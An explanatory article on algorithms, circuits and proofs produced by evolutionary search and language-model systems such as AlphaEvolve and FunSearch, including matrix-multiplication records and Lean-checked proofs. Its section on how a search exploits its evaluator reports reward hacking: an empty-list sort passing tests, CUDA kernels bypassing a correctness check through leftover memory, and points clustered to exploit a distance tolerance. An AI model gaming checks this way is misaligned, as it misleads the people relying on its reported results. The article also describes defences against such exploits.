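# AI-generated algorithms, proofs and code that neither people nor models could design directly

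## What it means for a result to go beyond its makers

Since the 1990s, engineers and mathematicians have used computer programs to obtain circuits, algorithms, proofs and software that no person worked out in advance. In the older method, a program makes random changes to a set of candidate designs, tests them and keeps the ones that perform best. In newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) writes the candidates and other software tests them. In both cases, people specify what the result must do and leave much of how it does it to the programs.

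To say that nobody could have designed a result directly may mean three things. The result may lie beyond human skill, so that no person would know how to construct it, however long they had. For example, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden relates in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the sculptor William Latham bred images with an evolutionary program and admitted he could not have imagined them himself. Or the result may lie beyond human effort, so that a person could manage any single step but not all of them. In November 2026, after working with Anthropic's Claude model, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, more than anyone could reasonably check by hand, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Finally, the result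 may lie beyond what the model itself produces in one pass, without search, tools or feedback.

A result can meet some of these three conditions without meeting the others. For example, a program may be beyond what a language model can write in a single attempt but well within human skill. The model may need hundreds of attempts, with test results after each, to write what an experienced programmer would finish in an afternoon. Showing that a result is beyond human skill is the hardest of the three, because a more skilled designer might always produce it later.

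### Emergence and novelty

These results are strange partly because their makers wrote down every rule that produced them and still did not know what would come out. The philosopher Mark Bedau defines this situation exactly in *Weak Emergence* (1997). His definition applies to a system made of many small parts, with a rule that governs how the parts change over time. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the rule and the system's external conditions (such as its starting state), but only by simulation, i.e. by applying the rule step by step.

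Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive the step before, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, will grow forever is to run the game. After 1,103 steps, the pattern settles into a stable state that fits inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau insists that even a being that calculated vastly faster than people would have to simulate the game, so the need to simulate doesn't come from human limitations. He adds that derivations of this kind can contain so much detail that nobody can survey them or understand how they work.

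Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the definition lets in too much, and adds the requirement that the large-scale states be algorithmically compressible, which means roughly that some description shorter than a full listing reproduces them. This matters for understanding because a compressible outcome at least has a shorter description for people to look for. Writers on language models use "emergent" differently. In the definition that *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes and criticises, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Weak emergence instead concerns whether anyone can foresee what a single system will do without running it.

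An emergent outcome need not be new or worth having. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever produced them from ideas that have never occurred in history, and she describes three ways of arriving at either. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. The second is to explore a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own accepted rules, and find new ideas within it. She thinks chemists and physicists spend nearly all their time doing this. The third is to transform the space by changing a rule, which allows ideas that were impossible before. For example, chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring.

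The BACON programs, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon began in the 1970s, show why the distinction is useful. They recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law, Kepler's third law and others from historical data. Most of these results were new only to the programs. The work was also exploration, because the programmers had primed the software to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest, whereas the original scientists' great step had been to ask whether nature contained such relationships at all. Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is not sharp, since even a trivial rule change permits something that the old rules excluded.

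### Why finding can be hard and checking easy

Boden predicted in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* that generating new ideas with AI would be less difficult than automating their evaluation. This still seems a fair worry for art, but in parts of mathematics and computing, evaluating ideas is easier than generating them.

People can check some answers that they could not have found themselves. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the number theorist Carl Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest in which he had five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. He could have tried every possible divisor up to the square root, which is about 90. Instead he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, and returned to trial division too late to solve the problem. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², and therefore (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A reader who would never have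 thought of this can confirm the answer with one multiplication. A factor found by any other method can also be checked directly, even if there is no proof that the method works in general.

Four tools rely on this gap and give different kinds of assurance. An evaluator is a program that automatically scores a candidate solution. It makes searching through thousands of bad candidates practical, but a high score shows only that a candidate did well on whatever the evaluator measures.

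A certificate is an object, such as a factorisation or a counterexample, that lets anyone check a claim with far less work than it took to find. The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate that 8051 is not prime.

A formal proof is written in a logical language that lets a computer check every step. The check works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone has followed the argument.

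Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people, and now AI systems, write and check formal proofs. It confirms that a proof establishes the claim written in the file, but it cannot confirm that this claim correctly states the famous problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out this limit.

### A circuit that worked before anyone could explain it

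Physical designs rarely come with certificates, so one can only build them and measure. The best-known early case of a machine-made design beyond its maker's understanding was checked by measurement alone. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in which an evolutionary algorithm configured a real chip to tell two tones apart. Given a square wave of 1 kHz or 10 kHz, the circuit had to hold its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

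The circuit had to distinguish periods of a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second without a clock or external components to time the signal, either of which would have made the task trivial. Its cells each pass on a signal within a few billionths of a second, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose cells and connections software can reconfigure. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits set what each of those hundred cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. He began with 50 random strings. For each one, the computer configured the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm produced the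 other 49 by choosing parent strings, favouring those with higher scores, and applying recombination and an average of 2.7 mutations per string.

No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all; the highest scorer output a constant 5 volts, and its score came from noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. Around generation 2,550, the circuits produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". At generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect apart from infrequent spikes, which disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run took two to three weeks.

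Thompson only then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He first traced every path by which a cell could affect the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. He then fixed cells one at a time at a constant value, keeping each change if performance held up and undoing it if performance fell. The working circuit used 32 cells. Some of the cells that he could not fix without doing damage had no connected path to the output. Fixing most of these caused only slight damage, such as a stray pulse or a short delay, but fixing the function of one cell degraded the circuit severely even though that function's output led nowhere. Thompson could only suggest that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later probing traced their influence to small delays in nearby signals, but the physical effect underlying the timing remained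 unidentified.

He argued that a person would not have designed this circuit because engineers break a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact. Otherwise they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. The evolutionary algorithm scored only the circuit's overall behaviour and needed no such restrictions. He thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, but allowed that a genius designer might prove him wrong.

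The same freedom also made the circuit sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. It worked across the range of about 10°C that its ancestors had experienced and began to fail outside it. When he moved the final population to a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

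### Was the result there all along?

A sceptic may reply that nothing here goes beyond anyone, because the winning 1,800-bit string was one of the possible strings before the experiment began and the algorithm merely picked it out. By the same reasoning, a theorem already follows from its axioms, and whatever a language model writes was latent in its training data.

This correctly describes the search space, but it doesn't address the difficulty of finding a working circuit within it. There are 2^1800 strings of that length, a number with 542 digits, and 5,000 generations of 50 circuits allow at most 250,000 trials. That comparison alone doesn't show how hard the search was, because nobody knows how many of those strings would have worked. Better evidence comes from Thompson's earlier attempts, which failed with a cruder evaluator that registered only whether the output voltage was above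 or below the threshold for a logical 1. The chip had the same capacities under both evaluators, so the later attempt succeeded because its evaluator rewarded very small improvements that the search could build on.

The same argument has been made about factoring. Pomerance recalls that in the middle of the twentieth century, most books largely ignored the factoring of large numbers because it was "doable in principle". A 1976 magazine column gave an estimate of 40 quadrillion years for factoring one 129-digit number, though other estimates were lower. Pomerance's quadratic sieve algorithm factored it in 1994. The factors had been fixed all along, but people could find them only once they had a better method and faster computers.

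The version about training data needs more care because it can be true. If a model's training data contained the solution, the model retrieved it, and the result is not historically new. If the data contained only the ingredients, the model is in roughly the same position as a mathematician with a university education, and we do not usually say that a theorem was already present in its author's lecture notes.

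Boden rejects the related complaint that a computer can do only what its program tells it to do. She replies that it can do only what its program enables it to do, which is a much weaker limit, and that a program may include rules for changing itself. Some critics accept this but still deny that anything fundamentally new can appear, because, they argue, the programmer has decided in advance which kinds of data the system can respond to. Boden answers them with another Sussex experiment, in which researchers trying to evolve oscillator circuits in hardware ended up with a primitive radio receiver. It picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor, and its behaviour depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in. The problem description did not mention radio waves. The receiver was latent in the "search space" only if that space included the monitor and the soldering iron,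 but then "latent" means only "physically possible", and every human invention was latent in that sense too. Boden grants that researchers could not confidently set out to repeat a result so dependent on accident.

### Four questions

Any result of this kind raises four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One test is whether the result is new to everyone. The factors of 8051 may be new to a pupil in an exam but not to anyone else, whereas Thompson's circuit was the first that anyone had evolved directly on an FPGA.

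One multiplication shows whether a factorisation is correct. The tone detector counted as correct if it behaved well on an oscilloscope within a certain range of temperatures.

A result may go beyond its makers' understanding. The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Two bodies from the Lean community certified it within a day of its release, but according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human yet fully understands it.

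It is hard to say whose design the circuit is. Thompson chose the task, built the apparatus and devised the scoring, and the experiment had failed without the right scoring. But he did not choose any of the connections in the final circuit, and he worked on a different project while the algorithm ran.

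## Algorithms found by evolutionary search with an automatic scorer

Thompson's evolutionary algorithm altered its bit strings at random. An evolutionary coding agent runs the same kind of search on programs, but a language model makes the changes. The model was trained on a great deal of code, so it can propose edits that a programmer might try. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the best-known agent of this kind, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

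### One cycle of the search

An AlphaEvolve user writes a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, and marks the parts of the program that the system may rewrite. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

Each cycle starts with a database of previously tried programs and their scores. The system selects one program as the parent and a few others as examples. Always choosing the top scorer would soon fill the database with near-copies of a single idea, so AlphaEvolve uses two older techniques to keep the population varied. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve largely separately. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length or complexity (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026) and keeps good programs of each kind, even if programs of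 other kinds score higher.

The system then assembles a prompt from the parent, the examples, all their scores and the user's instructions, sometimes adding equations or research papers. The language model returns edits, each with a passage quoted from the parent and its replacement. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the parent is a small image classifier that labels 86.2% of pictures correctly. The model writes that the network is too simple, increases its blocks of layers from three to six and changes the training method.

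The system applies the edits to make a child program and runs it under the evaluator. Easy tests come first, so that a broken program wastes little time, and only promising programs reach the expensive ones, which can take around 100 hours of computing per candidate. The child then enters the database with its scores and may become a parent itself. In outline:

```
database = {starting_program: evaluate(starting_program)}
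repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = select(database)
    prompt = build_prompt(task, parent, examples, scores)
    edits  = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edits, parent)
    scores = evaluate(child)
    if child is valid and scores well enough:
        add child and scores to database
return the best program in database
```

The language model does not change during this process. The system stores what it has learned about the problem in the database and passes it to the model through the prompt. Some other systems, such as EvoTune and TTT-Discover, also retrain the model on the results as they go, according to *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

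The user must also decide what the evolving program should produce. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of length four. An ordinary search starts from a random network and adds or removes links one at a time. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, instead evolved programs that build a network from scratch. This helps because the best networks often have a regular structure that a short program can describe, whereas a vast number of mediocre ones do not.

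However, a call to a language model is slow and expensive, and an ordinary search can test a vast number of networks in the same time. AlphaEvolve therefore usually works in what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode. Each evolved program is itself a search method, which gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best network found so far. Its score is the score of the best network it finds. One call to the model can thus start a search through millions of candidates. Several programs often contribute to the final network in turn, with early ones making large gains from a poor start and later ones making fine adjustments.

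### Earlier systems

Google DeepMind's first systems for discovering algorithms used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, rather than language models. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). AlphaDev (2023) searched for sorting routines, which it built one processor instruction at a time. It shortened a routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines.

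FunSearch (2023) added a language model to evolutionary search. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which the card game Set illustrates. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are either all alike or all different on each feature. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such triple, and the largest in the game has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496. FunSearch produced a program that built one with 512. The language model wrote only a short function that ranked the cards, and a fixed program went down the ranking and added each card that didn't complete a triple.

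Anyone can check the result without trusting the program. Any two cards determine the third card that would complete a triple, so a checker only has to go through the 130,816 pairs among the 512 cards and confirm that the third card is never in the collection.

FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis judged that both systems use the same basic idea. By his count, researchers had applied FunSearch successfully to four mathematical problems and AlphaEvolve to thirteen, plus matrix multiplication and some practical problems at Google.

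### Forty-eight multiplications

The usual way of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. His method also works on larger matrices. For example, one can cut a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and treat each block as a single number. The method then needs seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. This works because his formulas never swap the order of two factors. For matrices, unlike ordinary numbers, A × B and B × A are generally different.

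Every scheme of this type multiplies weighted sums of entries from the first matrix by weighted sums of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. Searching for a better scheme means searching for weights that give the right answer with fewer products. Anyone can check a scheme from its weights by multiplying out the formulas and comparing the result with the definition of the matrix product.

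AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimiser, which adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error, and the language model rewrote it. In the example that Novikov and colleagues give, 15 successive mutations added random noise, a penalty for weights far from whole or half numbers, and limits on weight size that loosen and tighten in cycles. The evaluator ran each optimiser from several random starting points. It rounded the weights to whole or half numbers so that a solution had to be exact, and recorded the fewest multiplications the optimiser reached and how often it reached that number. One of the evolved optimisers, rather than the language model itself, found a scheme with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

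Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the saving repeats. To multiply two N×N matrices, cut each into a 4×4 grid of blocks, apply the scheme, and do the same to every block product until only single numbers remain. If the scheme uses r products, the number of multiplications M(N) satisfies

M(N) = r × M(N/4), and therefore M(N) = N^(log₄ r).

With r = 49 the exponent is log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807, and with r = 48 it is log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792. The usual method takes over a billion multiplications for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices (1,024 = 4⁵). The scheme with r = 49 takes 49⁵, or about 282 million, and the scheme with r = 48 takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, which is roughly 10% fewer.

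Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting after 56 years. Nobody had previously found a recursive scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications for the rational, real or complex numbers. AlphaTensor had already reached 47, but only in arithmetic with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0. Mathematicians also knew of methods with fewer than 49, but these rely on swapping the order of factors, so they work for a single pair of 4×4 matrices of numbers but not recursively.

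Within about a month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) showed that complex numbers were unnecessary by giving a 48-multiplication scheme with only rational weights. The scheme works in any number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave another rational scheme with 48 multiplications. These improvements have human authors, which suggests that AlphaEvolve contributed partly by showing that 48 was possible.

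The team tried 54 matrix sizes, including 4×4. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of them and improved on it for 14. It fell short on the other two. For 3×3 matrices, it matched the record of 23 multiplications, but nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

### Faster methods already existed

Lower exponents than 2.792 were also already known for matrix multiplication in general. Dario Bini and colleagues proved a bound of 2.7799 in 1979, and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered it to 2.3755 by 1990. Their methods are asymptotic, which means they are guaranteed to use fewer operations only on sufficiently large matrices, possibly larger than any that anyone will ever multiply. A scheme for 4×4 blocks is at least concrete enough to write down and run.

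In August 2026 Google also applied AlphaEvolve to the asymptotic record. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem by Josh Alman and colleagues, who held the previous record of 2.371339. The theorem turns the search for a faster method into an optimisation problem. Any values that satisfy the problem's constraints prove a bound, even if better values exist. Dupont and colleagues reformulated the problem to run on graphics chips, which let them solve a version with nearly 7 million adjustable values instead of about 25,000. AlphaEvolve then rewrote their optimiser, and each new version took about five hours to test.

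The paper reports the two gains separately, which few papers of this kind do. The human-designed optimiser lowered the exponent by about 0.000097, and AlphaEvolve's changes lowered it by roughly another 0.000065, or 40% of the total, giving a new bound of 2.371177. The researchers expect that much larger improvements will need new mathematical ideas.

The August record lasted less than two months. In October, Zadeh (2026) reached 2.37115924 in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, using a different optimiser and about 213,000 adjustable values. The paper cites a public certificate, released without a paper, that also beats the August figure.

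| Year | Result | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, used recursively | 2.7925 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.37115924 |

The last step in the table changes the exponent so little that, even for matrices with a trillion rows, the leading term changes by only about 0.05%.

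### Does the model or the search do the work?

Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve needs all of its parts by removing them one at a time. They ran the tests on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In the "no evolution" version, the model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier attempts. Another version, tested only on matrix multiplication, used a small model instead of a mixture of small and large ones. Other versions left out the background information in the prompt, the system's ability to revise its own instructions, or its ability to edit more than one function.

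The full system did best on both tasks, and Novikov and colleagues report that every component improved the results significantly. They plotted each setting as a curve averaged over three runs. The experiment suggests that neither repeated requests to a good model nor an evolutionary loop around a weak model would have done as well. No version replaced the language model with random edits, so the experiment doesn't show how the loop would perform without a language model.

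Others doubt that the evolutionary part of these systems matters so much. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares popular systems with two simple methods. One asks the model to write a solution from scratch many times, and the other shows it a random choice of earlier programs that ran successfully. For mathematical bounds, simple and complex methods performed about equally well when they searched the same range of programs, and widening that range helped all of them. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* replies that these simple methods did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a similar agent, in any of the areas tested. But the method it proposes is also simpler than AlphaEvolve, and it reports competitive results.

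The strength of the language model matters more on some problems than on others. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less. On a fairly easy problem about inequalities, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the best model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because weaker models produce more varied ideas.

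If the search space matters most, so do the people who define it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve to discover constraints they had not stated and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only when they saw what their first evaluator rewarded. The model therefore did not produce these results alone, but the evidence also doesn't support the claim that any search would have found them.

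### Sixty-seven problems

Results across many problems show more about how often the method works than single records do. In the first AlphaEvolve paper, Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one in eleven dimensions, where the previous record was 592. Most of the improvements were small. On Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

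Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They concede that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of these improvements, but argue that AlphaEvolve's advantage is scale. Preparing a problem took a few hours on average, so four people could try dozens of problems that would otherwise each have needed a separate project.

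In search mode, the system produces one good object and a program that is often hard to read. In the study's generalizer mode, a program must solve a problem for every size, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. This is harder but more useful to mathematicians. For one problem, about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, formalised the proof in Lean. Tao wrote a separate paper inspired by AlphaEvolve's construction for a related problem.

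The study also reports that in several cases AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known result. It works best when each small improvement to a program raises the score a little, and it sometimes struggles otherwise, much as Thompson's search failed with a cruder score. In a blog post about the study, Tao singled out number theory, where AlphaEvolve made poor use of the problem's structure when designing sieve weights, even with expert hints. Mathematicians use these weights to estimate how many primes lie in a range. Tao acknowledged that the prompts may have been at fault.

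Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, later used AlphaEvolve to find structures that strengthen proofs about how hard certain problems are to solve, even approximately. In 2026, AlphaEvolve improved five records for Ramsey numbers. R(3,13), for example, is the smallest number of people that guarantees either three mutual acquaintances or thirteen mutual strangers. Znews' *Google gây sốc* reports that its lower bound rose from 60 to 61, and that the other four records also rose by one, after standing for between 6 and 20 years. Finding a pattern of acquaintance among 60 people that contains neither group proves the new bound.

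Outside researchers were cautious when AlphaEvolve appeared. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the Oxford mathematician Simon Frieder expected it to apply only to a "narrow slice" of tasks, and Huan Sun of Ohio State University wanted a broader community to test it. That broader testing has partly happened. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source agent that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers from December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Frieder's point about scope still stands, and Novikov and colleagues also acknowledge that the method requires an automatic evaluator.

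### Google's own engineering figures

Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own systems. The figures in this section come from Google, and outsiders cannot easily check them because they concern private hardware and software.

The clearest case is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while much of its processor capacity is still free, and the free part then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve improved the formula that ranks the available machines for each job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

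−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms of the formula add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Google says the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google preferred it to a solution based on reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it.

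AlphaEvolve also improved low-level code. It found a new way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one important routine 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It made another routine 32% faster by changing code that a compiler had already optimised. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, although design tools used later in the process independently found the same saving.

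A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more applications. Google's Spanner database wrote 20% less surplus data to storage. A model that corrects DNA sequencing errors made 30% fewer mistakes in detecting genetic variants. A logistics firm found routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one circuit design as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the next generation of chips. The list includes only successes, so it shows that the method is useful in many places but not how often it succeeds.

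### How a search exploits its evaluator

The loop keeps any program with a high score, however it got that score. If a mistake in the evaluator gives programs an easier way to score well than solving the problem, programs that use it survive and become parents, and later edits may build on it. This can happen without any intent to cheat the evaluator. A longer search has more chances to find the mistake because it tries more candidates.

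The problem of programs passing automatic tests without doing the intended task is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects many examples. In one, researchers gave GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, a sorting program with a bug and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers out of order.

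The best-known recent case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, short programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed that these ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard software. Outside programmers examined the published kernels and quickly found that some did not work. One that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster was about three times slower.

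The flaw was in how the evaluator handled memory. It ran the standard version of an operation to get the right answer, then ran the new kernel and compared the results. The kernel's output could be assigned the same memory that had just held the right answer. If the kernel left some or all of that memory untouched, the right answer was still there, so the kernel appeared both correct and extremely fast. Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check, apologised, and said it would tighten the evaluator and revise the paper. In September 2025 its researchers published a new benchmark designed to resist such exploits.

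Mathematical evaluators have the same weakness. In his blog post, Tao recalls asking AlphaEvolve for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first evaluator allowed a very small error when checking whether distances were equal. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same spot, so their distances to any other point were close enough to count as equal. Georgiev and colleagues therefore consider the choice of verifier critical to the quality of the results.

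Even an evaluator without bugs can mislead if its scores depend on luck. The top scorer in Thompson's first generation ranked first because of noise. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports a modern case in the design of scaffolds, programs that organise several calls to a language model to solve a task. Scores on the usual tests varied so much that every automatic search picked a scaffold that did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

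### Making the score harder to fool

The standard defence is to test the winning program on cases not used in the search. Google tested its job-scheduling formula on recent workloads that were not used to evolve it, then measured the results after installing it. For the matrix routine, it used half of the realistic input sizes in the search and kept the other half for the final test. Such tests catch programs that fit the search cases too closely, but they would not have caught Sakana's kernels, because the right answers would also have been in memory for the hidden cases.

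For mathematical results, exact arithmetic removes the small tolerances that AlphaEvolve exploited in the polygon problem. Dupont and colleagues searched with ordinary, slightly inexact computer arithmetic, then converted the result to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Some quantities involve logarithms, which fractions cannot express exactly, so the check replaced each one with a fraction rounded in the direction that makes the bound harder to prove.

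A separate evaluator can also re-score the result. Zadeh's verifier expands the whole construction and recalculates the bound instead of reusing the optimiser's compact way of storing the construction, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the other. Anyone can run the verifier offline with standard Python. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) publishes audits of access to the evaluation along with its run records. Such audits matter more as agents gain the ability to open files and run programs during the search.

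Another option is to limit what the evolved program can do. The job-scheduling formula only ranks machines that Google's existing software has already approved, so a bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Such limits were not possible for the rewritten compiler code, so the system compared it with the original on random inputs during the search, and human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

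In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a project in which teams of agents based on its Gemini 4 model looked for quantum computing circuits that need fewer resources. The company could not test the candidates by running them on today's small quantum processors or simulating them on ordinary computers, according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026). The agents therefore had to write a formal proof of each result, and an idea entered their shared notebook only after its proof had been verified in Lean. Every four hours, agents from the different teams met in a virtual conference to compare proposals.

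Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026) reports that, for most tasks, the researchers measured resource use as the number of error-corrected quantum bits multiplied by the number of operations of a particularly resource-intensive type. This product fell by a factor of 11.8 for a simulation of nuclear fusion and 290 for a routine that calculates arcsines. Lean checked both that each circuit did its job and that it stayed within the stated resources, so a circuit could not score well by computing the wrong thing. However, Google chose the baselines, and Infobae found no mention of an independent evaluation. Google published the specifications and verified solutions, so other groups can check the proofs and compare the circuits with their own baselines. The full simulations would still need more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers are likely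 to have.

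## Proofs found by language models and groups of agents

AlphaEvolve can improve a program in small steps because its evaluator scores every version. Proofs can rarely be improved this way, because an argument with one false step does not prove its claim, and it is hard to tell whether an unfinished argument is nearly complete or cannot work. Language models have still written proofs of claims that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, mostly in ordinary mathematical prose and with no score to guide them.

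An early, widely noticed claim of this kind was mistaken. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil claimed on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten open Erdős problems and advanced eleven others. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". When Bloom marks a problem as open, he means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

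Problem 339 on Bloom's list is one such find. It concerns sets of whole numbers from which one can build every sufficiently large number by adding at most r members. (The square numbers are such a set for r = 4.) Erdős asked how many numbers one can still reach by adding exactly r different members. Newsinfo's *Архив математики вскрыт* reports that GPT-5 Pro pointed to a 2003 paper by three mathematicians whose fourth theorem directly implied the answer. The answer was therefore already in the literature, but the website had not recorded it. Matching a question to a theorem worded differently is still useful, and Tao considered literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

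### How a model attempts a proof

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. In a proof attempt, the model might test the claim on small cases, propose an intermediate result, find a case where that result fails, and try another approach. Two OpenAI researchers, Wei and Hsu, described the training method, reinforcement learning, to Scientific American in 2025. It rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour, which makes good behaviour more likely. Late in the project, the team also let the model work on each problem for hours instead of minutes, and Hsu said the extra time brought surprising gains.

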